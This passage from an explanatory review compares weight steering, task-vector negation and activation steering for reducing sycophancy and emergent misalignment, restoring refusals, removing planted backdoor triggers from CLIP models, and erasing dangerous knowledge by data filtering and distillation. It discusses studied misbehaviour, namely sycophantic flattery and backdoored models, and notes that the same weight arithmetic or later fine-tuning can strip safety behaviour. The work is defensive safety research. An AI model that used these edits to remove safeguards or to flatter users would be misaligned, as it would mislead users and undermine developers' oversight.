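The second run also gets around the weakness of plain negation on strong behaviors, at least for the first step. Call that direction g, and suppose the two words are the only plausible ones. If the model gives the sycophantic word a probability of 0.95, τ+ is 0.05ηg. At a probability of 0.5, it is 0.5ηg. In both cases w is ηg, so for a strong behavior most of w comes from the run that trained the opposite. Over many prompts, plain negation gives the most weight to the prompts on which the model was least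 sycophantic, while the contrast weights them all equally.

After many steps the cancellation is less complete, because the two copies have moved to different weights. Random differences between the runs don't cancel at all. If the random parts of the two task vectors are independent and equally long, the random part of w is about 1.4 times as long as either. w also keeps anything that correlates with the behavior in the training data. If the sycophantic answers are warmer, subtracting w will also make the model colder.

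### Sycophancy, misalignment and refusal

Fierro and Roger compare their method, weight steering, with activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the network's activations (its internal values) each time it runs. On sycophancy tests that differ considerably from the training questions, activation steering had little effect. Weight steering had more effect, especially on the content of the answers rather than their tone, and it did so before general abilities declined.

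In a second sycophancy experiment, they fine-tuned a model to find greatest common divisors. Each problem came with the user's guess, which was always right in training and always wrong in the test. A model could get every training problem right by repeating the guess, but it would then fail the test. Subtracting the sycophancy direction reduced the copying and preserved the arithmetic gains.

The misalignment experiment tested whether adding an "evil" vector, rather than subtracting one, would make the model pick the unethical option in multiple-choice questions. Weight steering carried over to these questions better than activation steering did. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering also led to more mismatches between the reasoning and the final choice. These results show that the vector affects more than the training questions, but they are only indirect evidence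 that subtracting it would make a misaligned model safe.

In the refusal experiment, fine-tuning a model on school mathematics problems, with no refusals in the data, made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Weight steering with a small set of blatantly harmful questions partly restored refusals on harmful questions worded like mathematics problems, but activation steering with the same data did not. The simplest alternative, mixing refusal examples into the mathematics training, also generalized surprisingly far, so a developer who controls the fine-tuning may not need weight arithmetic.

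The difference between the two kinds of steering may come from how each changes a layer, which computes Wx + b from its input x. As *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out, activation steering changes only b, so it shifts the layer's output by the same amount for every input. A weight edit changes W, so its shift, −αΔWx, depends on the input. The shift can be large for a prompt that invites flattery and small for a request to sort a list.

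But Fierro and Roger tested only one family of activation methods, and the choice of method matters. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which steering against sycophancy worked only in a few middle-layer attention heads, the small units that pass information between words. Fierro and Roger also acknowledge that their tasks were simple and that they measured side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests. They worry most that subtracting weights may remove only the kinds of misalignment that people can recognize and write examples of.

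### An independent test on refusals

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tested contrastive weight steering on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a chat model with about 4 billion weights. They trained one copy to refuse harmful requests and another to comply with them, then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's and added the difference to the original model. This is the same as subtracting the vector for compliance. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused. The last column is for a model fine-tuned only on refusals, without steering.

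| Category | Unedited | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | Refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 83.6 / 2.2 | 96.0 / 7.8 | 99.2 / 42.0 | 99.8 / 57.0 |
| Hate | 64.6 / 0.4 | 86.4 / 1.0 | 92.4 / 1.4 | 96.8 / 4.2 | 99.6 / 18.6 |
| Health | 4.6 / 0.4 | 47.2 / 4.2 | 89.0 / 40.2 | 99.0 / 89.2 | 99.4 / 83.4 |
| Legal | 1.0 / 0.4 | 23.8 / 3.2 | 81.8 / 34.4 | 96.6 / 86.4 | 99.2 / 90.8 |
| Sexual | 8.0 / 0.4 | 83.0 / 3.6 | 99.0 / 32.2 | 100.0 / 82.0 | 99.6 / 68.6 |

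At α = 1, the edit more than doubled refusals of criminal requests and barely changed refusals of harmless ones. No value of α worked well for health and legal advice. Between α = 1 and α = 1.5, refusals of harmless requests rose from about 4% to 40% on health questions and from about 3% to 34% on legal questions. Acceptable and unacceptable requests are harder to tell apart in these categories, and neither training run included harmless requests that could have shown the difference.

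Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last column to training in only one direction, but their figures only weakly support that. On health, the contrastive edit at α = 2 and refusal-only training both make the model refuse about 99% of harmful requests, and the contrastive edit makes it refuse slightly more of the harmless ones. The contrastive edit clearly has an adjustable strength. A fairer test would have scaled down the refusal-only vector too, and that vector might have done just as well.

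The comparison with activation steering is also mixed. With activation steering, this model refused 90.2% of criminal requests but also 68.0% of harmless ones, a much worse result than with weight steering at α = 1.5. With a version of activation steering that switches on only for suspicious prompts, the larger Llama-3.1-8B refused 81.8% of criminal requests and 1.8% of harmless ones. With a contrastive edit to one type of weight matrix, it refused 86.0% and 15.4%. When Kasliwal and colleagues restricted that edit to the weights that seemed to matter most for refusal, less than 5% of the total, the figures were 83.6% and 2.6%. General knowledge and arithmetic scores changed by at most 2.5 points in the two models they checked, but the Llama model's score for following instructions fell by as much as 8.5 points. All these results come from a single random seed.

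### Removing planted triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a small square, to a few training pictures and gives them a false label. The trained model behaves normally unless a picture contains the pattern, in which case it answers with the attacker's label.

Backdoors fit the theory of weight disentanglement better than toxicity does, because pictures with the trigger are a separate set of inputs. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, fine-tuned a backdoored CLIP model further on pictures with the trigger and the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor. They then subtracted the weight change from the backdoored model. For ViT-B/32 they used 2,000 such pictures, after an attack that had poisoned 3% of the training data. The scores are percentages:

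| Data and trigger | Accuracy before training | Backdoored | After negation | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, square patch | 61.5 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 91.4 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100, square patch | 62.5 | 88.8 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, square patch | 59.6 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 93.6 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, faint noise | 59.6 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, slight warping | 59.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

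Negation removed nearly all of the backdoor, and the models kept about 96% of their accuracy on clean pictures. Most of that accuracy predates fine-tuning, though, since CLIP could already classify 59.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Fine-tuning added 7.6 points, and removing the square-patch backdoor lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, almost half of that gain.

The success is a little surprising, because the backdoor was already so strong that extra training could hardly raise its success rate. The vector may be short, but a larger α makes up for that if the direction is right. The direction probably is right, since every training example teaches the same simple rule and the gradients should mostly point in similar directions. So a strong behavior can still be removable, and a behavior that takes many different forms may be harder to subtract than a strong but simple one.

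The researchers also backdoored a full CLIP model using image-caption pairs, then removed the square-patch backdoor by negation with 1,500 triggered examples. Attack success fell from 84.5% to 0.4%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.7% to 59.3%. CleanCLIP, a defense that retrains on 100,000 clean pairs, left attack success at 4.1% and accuracy at 51.4%. Gradient ascent on the triggered examples did about as well as negation when stopped after one or two passes, but accuracy often dropped sharply if it continued.

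These results assume that the defender knows the trigger and the label it produces. To handle cases where the defender doesn't, Abdelraheem and colleagues used DECREE, an existing tool that searches for a small pattern that makes the model represent all pictures similarly. They pasted the pattern onto clean pictures, recorded the label the model gave, and computed the task vector from these labeled pictures. In ViT-B/32, attack success fell below 1% for three kinds of trigger, though accuracy fell by about six points for the noise trigger. In ViT-L/14, the square patch still worked on 15.3% of pictures. DECREE does not detect a fourth attack, BadCLIP, whose patch the attacker optimizes against CLIP. Negation could remove that backdoor only when the defender already had examples of it.

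*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) derives that removing a backdoor almost completely requires an unlearning step that points directly opposite to the backdoor task and at right angles to the clean one. Subtracting the backdoor's task vector is designed to meet the first requirement and depends on disentanglement to meet the second. Unlearning with a reconstructed trigger that differs from the real one can fail to meet either requirement.

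### Tendencies and knowledge

Whether suppression is good enough depends on what the developer wants to remove. It could be a tendency, which the model shows without being asked, or knowledge or a skill, which the model can use when someone tries to elicit it.

Sycophancy does harm when a model tends to flatter people in ordinary use. A developer has no reason to erase the model's ability to flatter someone when told to play a courtier, because that ability harms nobody and any good language model needs it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, users can change the prompt but not the weights, and most people who ask whether their essay is good aren't searching for a prompt that brings the sycophancy back. The developer then only needs suppression that holds up across realistic conversations.

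After narrow fine-tuning on bad examples, such as insecure code, some models become broadly misaligned, which is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a small set of directions in the activations that exist before the bad training. Injecting these directions into a model without that training made it misaligned. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to zero, whereas removing a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. If a bad persona draws on something every such model contains, subtracting a weight vector may only make the persona less likely to appear, and what it draws on will probably remain. Removing the directions from the weight gradient instead had no effect, so a developer who knows which activations control a behavior may still not know which weight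 change to subtract.

Later fine-tuning is a problem even for tendencies, and it does not have to be malicious. Fine-tuning on Fierro and Roger's harmless mathematics problems still weakened refusals. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) stopped a model from strengthening the internal features behind emergent misalignment. This reduced the misalignment by up to 95%, but it came back with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. A robot policy that had lost a skill through negation recovered it after brief retraining. Developers should therefore retest an edited model after each round of fine-tuning.

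The developer can also repeat the edit. Several methods store a "safety vector" and add it to models whose safety has declined. *LSSF* (2026) makes this vector by fine-tuning a model on harmful data and reversing the change. Part of the reversed vector impairs general abilities, so the method tries to keep only the part that affects safety. *EnchTable* (2025) found plain task arithmetic unstable, so it uses the neural tangent kernel to constrain the harmful fine-tuning, which is meant to produce a cleaner vector. These methods transfer alignment that a model already has, as *Constitutional adapters* (2026) observes, so they depend on someone having first trained the good behavior.

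For tendencies, ordinary retraining is a strong alternative to weight arithmetic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned misaligned models on well-behaved answers, and most of these runs brought emergent misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Activation steering had a smaller effect in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), where it lowered the misaligned share of a 70-billion-weight Llama model's answers from 40.7% to between 20% and 25%. These experiments used different models and tests, so the results can't be used to rank the methods, but they do suggest trying retraining first when good examples are easy to write. Weight arithmetic is more attractive when the examples are narrow or when the developer wants to adjust the strength of the change afterwards.

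### What a developer needs

To subtract a behavior, a developer first needs examples that bring it out. These are easy to get for sycophancy, because the model will produce them on request. For a backdoor, the developer needs the trigger or a good reconstruction of it. If a behavior appears only in circumstances nobody has thought of, the developer has no examples to train on. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reduced sycophancy without examples or training by shrinking the dominant direction of a single weight matrix. This worked in ten of eleven models, but shrinking the direction aggressively damaged other abilities, and it is unclear how many other behaviors are concentrated in a single matrix.

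Fine-tuning on the examples must then strengthen the behavior itself, because a run that teaches the model only the format of the examples gives a vector for the format. The developer should check that the fine-tuned copy behaves worse than the original before subtracting anything. This requirement is awkward for dangerous knowledge, because the developer has to collect the dangerous material and train a copy on it, which makes the copy more dangerous than the original model.

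Finally, the tests have to cover forms of the behavior that the training examples did not. A model can score well on a sycophancy test by disagreeing with everyone. To catch this, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presents the model with users who hold opposite views on the same topic, including topics where one of them is right. In its tests, activation steering affected agreement with correct statements as strongly as sycophantic agreement, even though the model's activations distinguish the two. Weight edits need the same test, since a contrast between agreeable and disagreeable answers could easily produce a vector for agreement in general. A good backdoor test would include triggers that resemble the known one, and a good refusal test would include harmless requests that sound harmful.

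Weight arithmetic may also help find hidden forms of unsafe behavior. Fierro and Roger measured the cosine similarity between their "evil" vector and the weight changes from various fine-tuning runs. With a few odd exceptions, high similarity identified the runs that had caused emergent misalignment, without needing any examples of the model behaving badly. They call this result preliminary. Developers can't use a similarity score to predict what a model will do, but they could use it to choose which models to examine more closely.

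The same arithmetic can remove behavior that developers want to keep, so anyone with the weights can use it to make a model less safe.

### Dangerous knowledge in released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, and nobody can take back the copies. If the model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, that knowledge needs to be erased, because an edit that hides it only protects against people who don't retrain the model. No published relearning test shows that negation erases knowledge, and the test on the robot policy gives some reason to doubt that it does.

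The most dependable way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without texts related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two words from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to recheck some of these documents. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, and the models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards. They also tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning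 on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but gave the filtered models no new knowledge of biological threats.

A filtered model meets the relearning standard almost by definition, because it never had the knowledge. Filtered models could still answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense worked against fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but filtering a model that already exists means repeating all of its pre-training. Filtering also works only for material that a filter can recognize, such as biology papers, which have distinctive vocabulary. Flattery is harder to filter because it is spread across the internet.

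Distillation is a way to remove a capability from an existing model with less compute. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether training a model to act as if it lacked a capability erases that capability or only suppresses it. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a second on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same English-only teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. All three models behaved almost alike before this fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what their weights still contained.

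This suggests suppressing the ability first and then distilling the result into a fresh network, which copies what the suppressed model does and leaves behind what it hides. Lee and colleagues found that this slowed relearning substantially for three suppression methods. They also tried a cheaper version in which the new network starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed one:

θ_start = (1 − m)θ_suppressed + mβN

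where N is random noise, β sets its size and m sets how much of the old weights to discard. A larger m costs more training and gives more resistance. In its strongest form, this matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing power and with labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, with the dangerous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, the method also slowed relearning, but it cost 4.88 points of general knowledge. The researchers suspect that they distilled on too little data.

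None of Lee and colleagues' three suppression methods was task negation, and a negated model could work poorly as a teacher. Distillation copies the teacher's probability for every possible answer. If negation has made the right answer the least likely, as it may have done for handwritten digits in CLIP, the student has to learn which answer is right to rank it last. A developer who wants to combine negation with distillation should probably choose α so that the model's answers on the target are close to guesses, even if a larger α would give a lower score. Lee and colleagues chose to build on MaxEnt, which explicitly trains a model towards uniform guesses.
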